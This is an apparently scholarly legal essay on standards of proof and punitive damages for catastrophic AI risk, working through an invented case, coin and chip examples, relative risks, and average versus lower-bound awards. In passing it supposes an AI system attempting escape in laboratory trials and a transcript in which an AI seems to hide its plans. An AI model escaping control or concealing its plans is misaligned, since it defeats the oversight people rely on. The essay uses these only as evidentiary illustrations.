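The problem with Vars's reading is that it always resolves uncertainty about the risk in the defendant's favor. Jellema compares this to the philosopher Larry Laudan's complaint about criminal trials. Laudan argued that a high standard of proof already protects defendants, and that rules excluding evidence against them protect them a second time, which leads to more mistaken acquittals than the standard was supposed to allow. Jellema adds that being unsure of a probability is as much a reason to revise it upwards as downwards. In the invented case, the claim fails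 because the fact-finder has a 30% belief that the risk is tiny, even though it also has a 20% belief that the risk is very large.

Jellema's own example can be used to test the objection. It is a fictional law that lets a court send repeat violent offenders to a treatment facility for up to two years. Jellema assigns a cost of 1 to releasing someone who then commits a violent crime, 0.7 to confining someone who would have been harmless, 0.35 to confining someone who would have offended, and nothing to releasing a harmless person. Let *p* be the chance of a crime. Confinement has an expected cost of 0.35*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*), and release has an expected cost of *p*. Confinement is the cheaper choice when

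*p* > 0.7/1.35 ≈ 52%.

An earlier set of costs, in which needless confinement was only a tenth as bad as a missed crime, gave a threshold of about 10%. Jellema rejected that threshold as far too low and revised the costs.

The 52% threshold already reflects the harm of confining people needlessly, and *p* is the average risk, so it already reflects uncertainty about the estimate. If the court also demands 90% confidence that the risk exceeds the threshold, and its tool therefore has to predict a risk of about 65%, someone with an average risk of 60% would go free. Confining that person has an expected loss of 0.49, while release has an expected loss of 0.60, so the confidence requirement leads to the worse decision by the court's own figures. If 52% seems too low to justify confinement, the sensible response is to assign a greater loss to needless confinement, which raises the threshold openly.

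So the objection succeeds against preventive detention, at least for anyone who accepts that cost-benefit approach. It is weaker against punitive damages for a past act. A commitment court is trying to prevent a crime, so the chance of that crime is what matters. A jury considering punitive damages is deciding whether the company broke a rule. If the rule forbids risks of 1 in 1,000 or more, a company that created a risk of 1 in 100,000 did not break it. Similarly, a driver who may have been going 29 or 40 should not get a ticket just because the average of the possible speeds is above the limit of 30. The threshold defines the wrong, and the standard of proof protects companies that may not have committed it. The defendant gets that protection once, as it would for any other disputed fact.

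The defendant would get the same protection twice if lawmakers had also raised the risk threshold to guard against mistaken verdicts. In Texas, the requirement of an extreme risk seems to have a different purpose. In *Medina*, the state's Supreme Court worried about punishing ordinary careless driving. That concern is about who deserves punishment, and it would remain even if juries never made mistakes.

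The objection is stronger against Weil's proposal, because the proposal is meant to deter companies from creating risks and not only to punish those that broke a rule. A developer deciding whether to run another safety test would learn from these verdicts that it can avoid liability for an average risk of 1 in 400 if the experts disagree enough, but can be liable for an average risk of 1 in 1,250 if they mostly agree.

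## Whether the amount of evidence matters too

Suppose someone tosses an unfamiliar coin ten times and gets six heads. The best estimate of its chance of heads is 60%, but the true figure could easily be 50%. If 600,000 of a million tosses come up heads, the estimate is still 60%, but it is almost certainly right to within a fraction of a percentage point. Likewise, one explosion among 1,000 tested airbags and 1,000 explosions among a million both suggest a risk of one in a thousand, but the estimate from the larger test is far more reliable. Several scholars think a standard of proof should reflect this difference by requiring a plaintiff to have enough evidence as well as a high enough probability.

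### Neil Cohen's confidence intervals

In *Confidence in Probability* (1985), the law professor Neil Cohen tried to turn this intuition into a rule. He treated the probability that a plaintiff's claim is true as an estimate from a sample and put a confidence interval around it. A confidence interval is a range computed from sample data by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. Under Cohen's rule, the plaintiff wins only if the whole interval lies above the threshold, which is 50% in an ordinary civil case. Kaye (1987) sets out this rule in *Apples and Oranges* before attacking it.

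Cohen illustrated the idea with three sets of coin tosses:

| Result | Share of heads | 95% confidence interval | Does it exclude a fair coin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 heads in 50 | 54% | 40% to 68% | No |
| 51 heads in 100 | 51% | 41.2% to 60.8% | No |
| 26,000 heads in 50,000 | 52% | 51.6% to 52.4% | Yes |

The coin that landed heads in 27 of 50 tosses has the highest share of heads, but the coin tossed 50,000 times is the only one Cohen would be confident is biased.

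His legal example is a made-up case, *High-Tech Supply Company v. Hacker*. High-Tech mails a computer chip to a customer named Hacker, and the chip never arrives. Under the contract Hacker must pay anyway, provided the chip worked when High-Tech sent it. High-Tech had picked it at random from a batch of 1,000 that it bought at auction from a bankrupt manufacturer. It had tested 100 of them, and 51 worked. The chance that the lost chip worked is therefore about 51%. The standard deviation of that estimate is 0.05, so a one-sided 95% interval starts at

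0.51 − (1.645 × 0.05) ≈ 0.428.

Because 42.8% is below 50%, High-Tech loses.

### Kaye's objections

Kaye replied that a confidence level describes how often a method succeeds, not a degree of belief. If many people each tested 100 chips and computed a 95% interval, about 95% of their intervals would cover the true share of working chips. That does not make 95% the probability that the true share lies in the particular interval High-Tech computed. To find that probability, a court would also have to consider how likely each possible share was before anyone tested a chip, and the formula for the interval leaves that out.

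A simplified version of the case shows the difference. Suppose the batch came from one of two machines. In every batch from the poor machine exactly 50% of the chips work, and in every batch from the better machine exactly 60% do. The poor machine makes twice as many batches, so before the test there is a two-thirds chance that it made this one. A result of 51 in 100 is more typical of the poor machine, and Kaye calculates that it raises that chance to 81%. The probability that the lost chip worked is then

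(81% × 50%) + (19% × 60%) ≈ 52%,

and High-Tech wins. (The 81% contains an arithmetic slip. The exact figure is 91%, which gives the lost chip a 51% chance of having worked, so High-Tech still wins.) In this version no batch has fewer than 50% working chips, so the true share is certain to be above 42.8%. The "95%" interval contains it with a probability of 100%.

One can fairly object that the two machines bias the example by ruling out the bad batches that worried Cohen. Kaye admits that the set-up is contrived and suggests allowing a range of possible shares instead. If every share from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the test, the probability that the lost chip worked is 52/102, or about 51%, and High-Tech wins again.

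Cohen recognized that a 95% confidence level might be too strict for a civil case, and preferred a level at which the two kinds of mistake are equally likely. Kaye compared this "equalized" rule with two others. In this comparison, the issue is which machine made the batch, not whether the lost chip worked.

| Rule | Working chips in 100 needed to find for the better machine | Wrong when the poor machine made the batch | Wrong when the better machine made it | Wrong overall |
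|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence | 58 | 5% | 34% | 15% |
| Equalized | more than 55 | 15.9% | 15.4% | 16% |
| More probable than not | 57 | 8% | 27% | 14% |

In the overall rates, the poor machine's batches get twice the weight because there are twice as many of them. For example, the overall rate for the 95% rule is (2/3 × 5%) + (1/3 × 34%) ≈ 15%.

Cohen thought that equalizing the two error rates would treat the parties equally. Kaye answered that the preponderance standard treats the two mistakes as equally serious, so a court should make as few mistakes as possible rather than make the two kinds equally common. The more-probable-than-not rule minimizes mistakes whatever the machines' rates of production. The differences in the table are small, but the equalized rule can be plainly wrong in a single case. With 56 working chips, a court following it would find that the better machine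 made the batch, although the probability of that is only about 43%.

Cohen published a reply, but what a confidence level means is a matter of definition, and on that Kaye was right.

### When the size of the sample matters

Kaye's objection applies to intervals computed from sample data alone. The lower bound used for a threshold finding is a percentile of the fact-finder's own distribution, which represents degrees of belief, so the objection does not apply to it. Kaye recommended that Cohen's supporters look at the Bayesian version of the interval, which is built from such beliefs.

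The chip example shows when the amount of evidence should affect a verdict. Suppose again that the batch is very large and that every proportion of working chips was equally likely beforehand. High-Tech might have to prove that the lost chip worked or, under a different contract, that more than half the batch works.

| Working chips in the sample | Probability that the lost chip worked | Probability that more than half the batch works |
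|---|---|---|
| 51 of 100 | 51% | 58% |
| 510 of 1,000 | 51% | 74% |
| 5,100 of 10,000 | 51% | 98% |

More testing barely affects the claim about the lost chip, but it matters a great deal to the claim about the batch. High-Tech could prove the batch claim by clear and convincing evidence only with the largest sample. A claim that an AI deployment carried a risk of at least one in a thousand is like the batch claim, because the probability itself is in dispute.

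This also limits a point that Kaye makes about lie detectors. David Raskin, a psychologist, estimated that at least 77% of criminal suspects whom a polygraph marks as deceptive really are. The statistician Joseph Gastwirth's work implied a margin of about 10 percentage points either way. Kaye argued that the margin does little to help a court decide, because the error could raise the figure as easily as lower it. That is correct if the question is whether a particular suspect lied, but the margin would matter if a statute allowed polygraphs only when they were at least 70% reliable.

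Plaintiffs in a catastrophe case could not satisfy Cohen's own rule. No such catastrophes are on record, so the confidence interval for their rate starts at zero and could never lie wholly above one in a thousand.

### Relative risks above two

Courts have mixed up confidence and proof in lawsuits over drugs, chemicals and medical implants. The evidence there often includes a relative risk, which is the rate of a disease among people exposed to a substance divided by the rate among people who were not. Suppose 10 in 100,000 unexposed people get the disease and 25 in 100,000 exposed people do. The relative risk is 2.5. Of every 25 exposed people who fall ill, about 15 would have stayed well without the exposure, so the chance that it caused a particular patient's illness is 60%. In general the chance is

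(relative risk − 1) / relative risk,

which passes 50% when the relative risk passes two.

Some judges have therefore required a relative risk above two. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a post on a legal blog, lists many of their rulings. In *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001), a federal court in New York excluded an expert's opinion on causation that contradicted the published studies, and noted that epidemiological evidence is sufficient only if it shows a relative risk greater than two. Another ruling on breast implants dismissed a relative risk of 1.24 as too close to one to take seriously.

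The doubling rule is at least aimed at the right question, whether this patient's illness more likely than not came from the exposure. Some courts have also wanted a 95% confidence interval that excludes one, the value at which exposure has no effect. Suppose a study finds a relative risk of 2.5 with an interval from 0.9 to 6.9. Someone who knew nothing else about the subject would be roughly 96% sure that the exposure raises the risk, and 67% sure that it more than doubles it. A court that rejected the study because the interval includes one would be demanding near certainty from a plaintiff who has to show only that the claim is more likely than not true. A judge has good reason to be wary of a single study, which may be biased, but should account for that by assigning the claim a lower probability, not by raising the standard of proof.

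Confidence intervals can also make a study look more reliable than it is. They account only for chance variation in the sample, but in *Brock v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1989), a case about birth defects and the drug Bendectin, a federal appeals court thought they had already accounted for other sources of error in the studies. If an AI system attempted to escape in 3 of 3,000 laboratory trials, the 95% interval would run from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340. That range would not include the larger doubt about whether the laboratory resembled the real world.

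The doubling rule can also miss harm. If a chemical makes people ill five years early but doesn't change how many eventually fall ill, the relative risk over a lifetime is one, even though everyone who fell ill was harmed. The epidemiology chapter of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for federal judges, has used such cases to argue that a doubled risk is an unreliable guide to causation. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that researchers can calculate relative risks for separate periods after exposure, which would reveal the early cases. That is a good answer when the studies have recorded enough about timing.

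The manual's fourth edition came out in 2025. Its epidemiology chapter, the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (2025), carries over much of the 2011 chapter, according to Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026). Its statistics chapter, the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (2025), treats interval estimates and posterior probabilities under separate headings. A posterior probability is a degree of belief after seeing the evidence, so the chapter draws the distinction Kaye wanted lawyers to observe.

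### How much evidence is enough

The million tosses add what the economist John Maynard Keynes more generally called weight. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, explains that Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from its weight, the amount of relevant evidence behind that probability. Evidence can lower the probability while adding weight, as when a forecast of calm weather makes wind tomorrow less probable. Lawyers use "the weight of the evidence" differently, to mean the balance between the two sides. If both sides double their evidence, the balance may stay the same while the weight in Keynes's sense increases.

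A court that required weight could reject a claim about a one-in-a-thousand risk even if the jury was 80% sure of it, on the ground that the jury had seen only a few logs and one expert. But the plaintiffs would need to know how much more to bring. Keynes doubted that anyone could measure weight, and was unsure what practical use it had. The philosopher Henry Kyburg later suggested a measure, which Peden develops and defends. If the evidence supports a range of probabilities from *x* to *y*, then

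weight = 1 − (*y* − *x*).

This works badly for small risks. If all we know about a coin is that its chance of heads is between 40% and 60%, the weight is 0.8. In the invented case, the possible risks run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, so if the evidence supported just that range, the weight would be 0.99. By this measure, the AI risk would be the better understood of the two, although its highest value is a thousand times its lowest. To avoid this, a court would have to compare ratios instead of differences.

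Additional relevant evidence can also leave people knowing less. Peden borrows an example from the philosopher Brian Weatherson, in which you wonder whether another poker player has a straight flush. Before you look at her, the chance is exactly 40 in 2,598,960, or about 1 in 65,000. Her expression and her history of bluffing are relevant, but after considering them you may no longer be able to give a precise figure. A transcript in which an AI system seems to hide its plans could likewise prevent a precise estimate of risk, and it would be strange to penalize plaintiffs for producing it.

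In *Do We Need a Calculus of Weight to Understand Proof*, Kaye argues that courts don't need a separate measure of weight, because a juror can allow for missing evidence in the probability itself. If the plaintiffs could easily have obtained the system's logs and did not, the juror may suspect that the logs would have weakened their case.

### The rodeo and the missing tickets

Kaye was responding there to L. Jonathan Cohen, an Oxford philosopher who wanted courts to abandon ordinary probability. In Cohen's best-known example, 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 499 have paid. The organizers sue one spectator and offer no other evidence, so the probability that he did not pay is 50.1%. Cohen calls it manifestly unjust for the spectator to lose, in a passage reproduced on the Harvard Wiki. If the organizers could win against him, they could presumably win against everyone else in the same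 position and collect 1,000 admission fees, even though 499 people had already paid.

Cohen proposed grading evidence by how many of the relevant ways of being wrong it has eliminated. The plaintiffs in an AI case would list the innocent explanations for the system's behavior, such as a fault confined to one function, tampering, or an operator's mistake, and rule them out one at a time. This is a sensible way to investigate a defect, but it is less useful when everyone agrees on the defect and disagrees about how likely it was to cause a disaster. Cohen's grades can rank claims as better or worse supported, but a court cannot add or multiply them as it can ordinary probabilities, so they do not help it combine a 50% belief in one risk with a 20% belief in another.

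In *Paradoxes, Gedanken Experiments and the Burden of Proof*, Kaye (1981) replied that ordinary probability theory can explain why a few courts have refused to let plaintiffs win on background statistics alone. The rodeo's organizers should have had better evidence at little cost, perhaps by issuing tickets, and their failure to produce it counts against them. Kaye doubts that they should lose if they could not have done better. In *On Analyzing the Standards of Forensic Evidence*, Cohen continued to defend his position against another critic, but Kaye's explanation seems simpler, and it doesn't require a second kind of probability for the courtroom.

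Dale Nance, an evidence scholar, keeps Keynes's idea of weight but uses it to decide when a case is ready for a verdict. The judge ensures that the parties have presented the evidence they reasonably could. The jury then compares the probability with the standard of proof, without considering weight. Plaintiffs who allege a one-in-a-thousand risk would have to seek the developer's logs and test results and have a competent person examine them, but they would not have to show that the resulting estimate was precise.

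Kaye similarly suggested in 1987 that gathering more evidence be treated as a third possible decision alongside the two verdicts. In the invented case, the fact-finder is 70% sure that the risk reached one in a thousand, and a 75% standard implies that a wrong finding for the plaintiffs is three times as bad as a wrong finding for the company. If those losses are set at 3 and 1, a finding for the plaintiffs has an expected loss of 30% × 3 = 0.9, and a finding for the company has an expected loss of 70% × 1 = 0.7. An examination of the software that settled the matter would remove the expected loss of 0.7, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that on the same scale. If no such examination is possible, the court should find for the company because that has the lower expected loss, and the small amount of evidence is not an additional reason to do so.

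The main objection to Nance's approach is that a case can be ready for a verdict while the evidence is still very poor. With AI catastrophes that will be normal, since the best available evidence may consist of a few experiments and some experts who disagree. But a court cannot wait for evidence that does not exist, and if it refuses to decide, it has in effect decided for the defendant. (A developer who could have gathered the evidence and chose not to is a different problem.)

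### Beliefs that new evidence could overturn

Another approach requires a belief to be stable. If the next ten tosses all come up tails, the estimated chance of heads drops from 60% to 30% for the coin with six heads in ten, but barely changes for the coin with 600,000 in a million. *Reasonable Doubt, Robust Evidential Probability and the Unknown* (2023) lists several scholars who think criminal proof must be robust in this way, including Ho, Stein, Di Bello and Urbaniak. The worry is that a juror can be very confident based on evidence with large gaps.

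For plaintiffs in an AI case, stability would mean that plausible new evidence was unlikely to push the jury's confidence below 75%. Suppose the jury is 80% sure that the risk reached one in a thousand, but nobody has run a certain test. There is a two-thirds chance that the test would raise its confidence to 95% and a one-third chance that it would lower it to 50%. The average of those outcomes is

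(2/3 × 95%) + (1/3 × 50%) ≈ 80%,

as it has to be, since a juror who expected the test to lower her confidence on average should have lowered it already. Under a strict stability rule the plaintiffs might lose because of the one-third chance. Yet if somebody ran the test, they would win two times out of three.

So instability is a good reason to run the test. If nobody can run it, the rule counts the possible bad result and ignores the good one, which was more likely. The rule also needs a limit on which evidence to imagine, because almost any belief would change if the right document turned up. A limit such as "evidence that the parties could reasonably have obtained" makes the rule very similar to Nance's.

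### Distributions and ranges

The philosophers Rafal Urbaniak and Marcello Di Bello have defended a higher-order version of legal probabilism, in which a fact-finder's opinion should be a distribution over probabilities because a single number leaves out too much. The coin with six heads in ten tosses would have a wide distribution, and the coin with a million tosses a very narrow one. For a plaintiff who must prove a threshold, this view leads naturally to requiring a lower bound of at least one in a thousand.

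Kyburg thought such distributions were unnecessary. *Higher Order Probabilities* (1987) uses the example of a die whose bias is unknown. You can assign probabilities to the possible biases, but to bet on the next roll you average over them, so one ordinary probability calculation is enough. Kyburg concluded that second-order probabilities "have nothing to contribute conceptually" to the analysis of uncertainty. The computer scientist Judea Pearl went further in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, arguing that the model behind a probability already contains information about how accurate that probability is.

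They are right about bets on events. If the parties in the invented case had to bet on a catastrophe, they could use the average of the three possible risks, about 1 in 400, and lose nothing. But a threshold finding is about the risk itself, as the chips showed, and two distributions with the same average can lead to different findings. Kyburg allows for this, because the single joint calculation he recommends includes probabilities for the different biases. He rejected a new kind of probability to describe them, which a fact-finder doesn't need.

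The fact-finder may be unsure of the 30%, 50% and 20% themselves. Supporters of imprecise probability would let it give ranges instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes such models as a way around some problems with precise ones. If the fact-finder can say only that its belief in the lowest risk is between 20% and 40%, its confidence that the risk reached one in a thousand is between 60% and 80%, a range that extends both below and above the 75% standard. A cautious court would use the 60%, and the plaintiffs would lose. To win, they would have to raise the bottom of the range to at least 75%.

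Evidence may not be able to narrow a juror's range of probabilities. If a juror starts with a completely open mind, represented by a range from 0% to 100%, the opinions that make up the range include some so stubborn that no realistic amount of evidence would change them. The range then stays at 0% to 100% however long the trial lasts, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. The juror can avoid it by starting with a narrower range, but must then justify the ends of that range, which may be no easier than justifying a single number. Lassiter (2019), in *Representing credal imprecision*, favors hierarchical models over sets of probabilities. These models put a distribution over the uncertain quantities, and evidence can gradually narrow that distribution.

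Ranges are more useful as a check on a verdict than as a rule for reaching one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Meester and Sjerps that forensic experts present a table showing what their evidence implies under a range of reasonable starting beliefs. An expert on AI risk could do the same. If the risk passed the threshold under every reasonable starting belief, the jury could stop arguing about which one to choose. If it passed only under some, the jurors would at least know that their disagreement was about starting beliefs.

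### Knowing that a risk was high

The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that legal proof requires knowledge, and that people can know probabilities as well as ordinary facts. For example, someone who has counted the tickets in the drum knows the chance of drawing the winner. On this account, a civil juror must know that the claim is more likely than not, and a lucky or careless belief that it is 80% likely isn't enough. This gives another explanation of the rodeo case, since a juror with no information about the particular spectator may not know that *he* probably didn't pay.

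To know something, a person must be able to rule out the relevant alternatives. Plaintiffs whose airbag came from a tested batch could do that easily, but it would be much harder for plaintiffs in the invented case, where the company's experts say the risk was 1 in 100,000. A juror who cannot show that those experts are wrong does not know that the risk was at least 1 in 1,000.

How strict the requirement is depends heavily on what the juror has to know. If she must know that the risk reached the threshold, a civil plaintiff must meet a requirement at least as strict as a criminal prosecutor's, and a company could defeat the claim with one credible expert. If she must know only that there was a 75% probability that the risk reached the threshold, she can admit that the company's experts may be right. The requirement is then close to the ordinary standard, except that her 75% must also have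 a sound basis in the evidence. A court would still need some way to decide which alternatives are relevant. A judge who told the jurors to disregard the possibility of a harmless, isolated fault would have decided most of the case for them.

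## Lower bound or average when the risk sets the award

Suppose a jury has decided that the company in the invented case must pay punitive damages, and the law uses a formula like Weil's to set the amount. The jury now needs a single figure for the risk. It could use the average of the three possible values, the median, or the lower bound, which is the value it is at least 75% sure the risk reached. Both sides accept that a catastrophe would have done $1 trillion of harm, so each figure leads directly to an award:

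| Figure used for the risk | Award with three possible risks | Award with a lognormal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $2.5 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Median | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Lower bound at 75% (25th percentile) | $10 million | $390 million |

The right-hand column uses the lognormal distribution from the discussion of thresholds, with a median of 1 in 1,000 and a 90% range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. With three possible risks, the choice of figure changes the award by a factor of 250, although the evidence and the jury's beliefs are the same. A threshold finding at a heightened standard requires a jury to use the lower bound, but a finding on the amount doesn't have to, even in a state that applies that standard to the amount too.

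### Why expected harm depends only on the average

Imagine 1,000 companies in the same position as this one, and suppose the jury's beliefs are accurate. Then 300 of the companies created a risk of 1 in 100,000, 500 created a risk of 1 in 1,000, and 200 created a risk of 1 in 100. The number of catastrophes to expect is

(300 × 1/100,000) + (500 × 1/1,000) + (200 × 1/100) ≈ 2.5.

At $1 trillion each, that is about $2.5 trillion of expected harm, or $2.5 billion per company. In general, if P(*r*) is the probability the jury assigns to the risk having been *r*, the probability of a catastrophe is the sum of P(*r*) × *r* over all possible values of *r*. That sum is the average risk, and it accounts for the jury's uncertainty about the risk. A company whose risk was known to be 1 in 400 would have created almost exactly the same expected harm as this one.

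If the harm is uncertain too, the jury should multiply each possible risk by the harm that goes with it before averaging. Suppose a defect that gave a 1 in 100 risk would also have made the catastrophe twice as bad. This method then gives $4.5 billion. Multiplying the average risk by the average harm gives only $3 billion, because it ignores that the worst harm goes with the highest risk.

### When a percentile is the right figure

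A court might have a different aim, which is to get as close as it can to the right award in the case before it. Each possible risk implies an award that would be correct if the jury knew the risk. Say that every dollar above the correct award costs *a*, and every dollar below it costs *b*. Start with an award of nothing and raise it a dollar at a time. Let *F* be the probability that the correct award is lower than the current one. The next dollar then adds an expected cost of *F* × *a* and saves (1 − *F*) × *b*. The court should stop when these are equal, which happens at

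*F* = *b* / (*a* + *b*).

If the two errors are equally bad, *F* is one half and the best award is the median. If overcharging is three times as bad, *F* is one quarter and the best award is the 25th percentile. A 3 to 1 ratio also produces a 75% standard of proof, so anyone who thinks the same ratio applies to each dollar of the award should choose the lower bound.

With three possible risks, the expected costs are as follows, counting a dollar of undercharging as 1:

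| Award | Expected cost if overcharging is three times as bad | Expected cost if both errors are equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.5 billion | 2.5 billion |
| $1 billion | 2.7 billion | 2.1 billion |
| $2.5 billion | 6.0 billion | 3.0 billion |

The average does worst in both columns. It would be the best choice if the harm from an error grew with the square of its size, so that missing by $2 billion was four times as bad as missing by $1 billion. But the usual argument for the average concerns what developers expect to pay over many cases, not how close each award comes to the correct one.

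### What a lower bound does to incentives

A negative externality is a cost that someone imposes on others, and the textbook remedy is to make that person pay it. A carbon tax can do this for greenhouse gases because the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide is comparatively easy to estimate. Weil thinks a similar tax on AI risk would be hard to design because nobody knows how much each of a developer's decisions adds to the risk. Weil would have courts charge developers for the risk instead.

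Suppose the company knows in advance that it will face this lawsuit, and it can buy a safeguard for $600 million that would halve the risk, whichever of the three values is right. The safeguard would prevent $1.25 billion of expected harm, so it is worth buying. If juries award the average, the safeguard would also save the company $1.25 billion in damages, so the company would buy it. If they award the median or the lower bound, the company would not buy it, because it would save only $500 million under the median and $5 million under the lower bound.

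A lower bound also discourages testing. Suppose a company could run a test before trial that would reveal its system's true risk. It expects a 30% chance that the result would set the award at $10 million, a 50% chance of $1 billion, and a 20% chance of $10 billion, so its expected payment after the test is about $2.5 billion. Under the average rule, it would pay the same amount without the test. Under the lower-bound rule, it would pay only $10 million without the test, so testing would multiply its expected payment by about 250.

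A court could keep the lower bound and correct for it with a multiplier, but it would have to calculate the average first to find the right one. The multiplier would be 250 in the case with three possible risks and about 7 in the lognormal case.

A developer could reply that AI may benefit people who never pay the developer, and that a company that pays for all the harm it risks but collects only some of the benefit will build too little. Weil accepts that such benefits may exist but would reward them with grants, prizes and tax credits, since an exemption from paying for risks is a badly targeted subsidy. A lower bound would be an especially odd subsidy, because it would give the largest discount to the systems that people understood least.

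The deterrence argument depends on jurors having reasonable beliefs. If they consistently overestimate vivid dangers, awards based on the average of their beliefs will overcharge every developer. Using a lower bound would reduce that error, but it would do so by the right amount only by luck. And a developer that cannot predict what a jury will believe may not respond to the average as the argument assumes.

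### Punishing on a doubtful figure

Punitive damages are also a punishment, and it seems wrong to fine somebody $2.5 billion when the correct fine was probably smaller. Svihla and Harper of Indiana State University make this argument about compliance audits, where auditors check a sample of records and base a fine on the result. If the fine is a single best estimate, the organization pays more than it should about half the time. They consider using one end of a one-sided confidence interval instead, to give greater assurance that the fine is reasonable.

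The problem is worse for small risks. A few high values pull the average well above the median, so the average exceeds the true risk more than half the time. An award based on the average has a 76% chance of being too high in the lognormal case and an 80% chance with three possible risks.

But those overcharges are smaller than the undercharges. With three possible risks, the award would be too high by $1.5 billion or $2.5 billion, or too low by $7.5 billion. Weighted by their probabilities, the overcharges and undercharges each come to $1.5 billion. Awards based on the average are therefore correct in total over many cases, which is what deterrence requires. But that balance does not help a company that created a risk of 1 in 100,000 and pays 250 times the correct amount to offset awards against others.

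How much this matters depends on the purpose of the award. If the award is meant to be what this company deserves for what it did, there is a good case for using the lower bound. If it is a charge for danger, the 3 to 1 ratio, which treats a dollar too much as three times as bad as a dollar too little, is hard to defend. The heightened standard protects defendants from a mistaken finding of malice or recklessness, which damages their reputation as well as their finances. That does not by itself justify applying the same ratio to errors in the amount once the jury has properly made that finding. Setting the award too low also weakens the incentive to prevent a catastrophe whose victims could never collect anything.

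### When a few extreme estimates decide the award

Another practical weakness of the average is that a small belief in a high risk can change it greatly. Suppose one more expert testifies that the risk was 1 in 2. The jurors find this far-fetched but give it a 1% belief, which they take from the middle value. The average award triples from $2.5 billion to $7.5 billion, while the median and the lower bound don't change. Few people can tell whether their belief in something is 1% or 0.1%, but here that difference changes the average award by about $4.5 billion.

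A smooth distribution has the same problem. This table keeps the median at 1 in 1,000 and changes only how widely the jury's belief is spread:

| 90% range around the median | Award on the average | Award on the lower bound at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Half to twice the median | $1.1 billion | $750 million |
| A tenth to ten times the median | $2.7 billion | $390 million |
| A thirtieth to thirty times the median | $8.5 billion | $250 million |

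As uncertainty grows, the average award rises and the lower bound falls. About a tenth of the $8.5 billion comes from impossible risks above 100%, which are in the calculation only because a lognormal curve has no upper limit. Cutting the curve off at 100% is easy, but no evidence shows what shape it should have just below that.

A small chance of a very high risk can account for most of the expected harm. If a 1% belief in the highest figure is justified, a jury that ignores it leaves out most of the danger. The difficulty is in justifying the 1%, which a court can address directly. A judge can exclude an expert who offers a bare conclusion, as the Texas Supreme Court did in effect with the expert in the rattlesnake case. The parties can also show jurors how much of the award comes from each possible value of the risk, so that jurors can see when an $8 billion award rests on one witness.

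A lower bound can be as sensitive as an average, but to changes at a different point in the distribution. If the jurors move six percentage points of belief from the lowest risk to the middle one, they become 76% sure that the risk was at least 1 in 1,000. The lower-bound award then jumps from $10 million to $1 billion, while the award under the average rule rises only from $2.50 billion to $2.56 billion. The plaintiffs gain most under the average rule by finding an expert with a very high estimate, while the company gains most under the lower-bound rule by keeping just over a quarter of the jury's belief on a very low risk.

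### Heightened proof of misconduct and an average for the amount

A state could require clear and convincing evidence of the misconduct and then have the jury use the average risk to set the amount. This seems the best available rule for a charge meant to deter. A company would pay punitive damages only if the jury was highly confident that it had behaved badly enough, and it would then pay the expected harm.

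The state could not use the Ninth Circuit's model instruction, because it applies one standard to both decisions. The state's own instructions would have to explain what "average" means, since jurors might otherwise choose the value that seemed most likely.

The combination works most smoothly when the misconduct is separate from the size of the catastrophic risk, as it could be in Weil's clinical trial example. If the misconduct consists of creating a risk above some threshold, the lower bound determines whether the company pays at all. In the invented case, with a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the company pays nothing, but it would owe more than $2.5 billion if the jury's confidence rose from 70% to 75%. Any rule with a threshold creates a jump like this, but few jumps are as large.

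For deterrence, the jury should base the award on the average of its beliefs about the risk, even when that average is lower than the risk the plaintiffs proved. If a jury is 80% sure that a company's risk was 1 in 1,000 and 20% sure that there was no risk, the plaintiffs have proved a risk of at least 1 in 1,000. Courts usually treat a proved fact as certain, which would mean an award of $1 billion. But the expected harm is $800 million, because it includes the 20% chance of no risk. An award of $800 million will look as if the jury charged the company for a smaller risk than it found, but the reduction accounts for the jury's doubt.

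Even this rule would undercharge developers overall, since some reckless developers would avoid punitive damages because plaintiffs could not prove recklessness to the higher standard. Weil would also allow punitive damages for ordinary negligence, or even under strict liability, where a plaintiff doesn't have to show any fault. He thinks either state courts or legislators could make that change. It would serve deterrence better, but it would remove the protection of the heightened standard and much of the reason for calling the damages punitive.

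A judge might have to reduce the award under the Constitution, whichever figure the jury used. The Ninth Circuit's notes quote the US Supreme Court's view that single-digit multiples of the plaintiffs' compensation are more likely to be constitutional than ratios such as 145 to 1. If the plaintiffs in the invented case had lost $10 million in total, the ratio would be 250 to 1 using the average and 1 to 1 using the lower bound. A judge who allowed nine times their loss would reduce the larger award to $90 million. The plaintiffs could argue for an exception, because higher ratios may be acceptable when a particularly egregious act caused little economic loss, as can happen in a near miss. A judge can apply the limit after the verdict, so the limit is no reason for the jury to start from a lower estimate of the risk.

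### Reactor safety

American nuclear regulation uses averages for some purposes and cautious limits for others. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers how often a plant might have a serious accident, it compares the mean frequency with its safety goals, which makes sense for a question about expected harm.

The NRC is stricter when a reactor must stay within a physical limit. In normal operation, water boiling on a fuel rod forms small bubbles that carry heat away. If a film of vapor covers the rod instead, the rod heats up sharply, and the fuel can eventually fail and release radioactive material. The NRC's *Thermal and Hydraulic Design* (2007), which guides the staff who review licence applications, sets a criterion of at least a 95% probability, at the 95% confidence level, that the hot fuel rod in the core avoids forming this film during normal operation and expected disturbances.

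One of the two 95% figures is how probable success has to be, and the other is how strong the evidence for that probability has to be, like the two parts of the test in *Brooks*. For example, 59 independent trials without a failure would meet the criterion, because a run of 59 successes would happen less than 5% of the time if the chance of success were only 95%. The NRC explains that the design needs enough margin to keep the fuel within its limits. Whether it does is a pass-or-fail question, so the rule supports a cautious bound for threshold findings and has little bearing on amounts.

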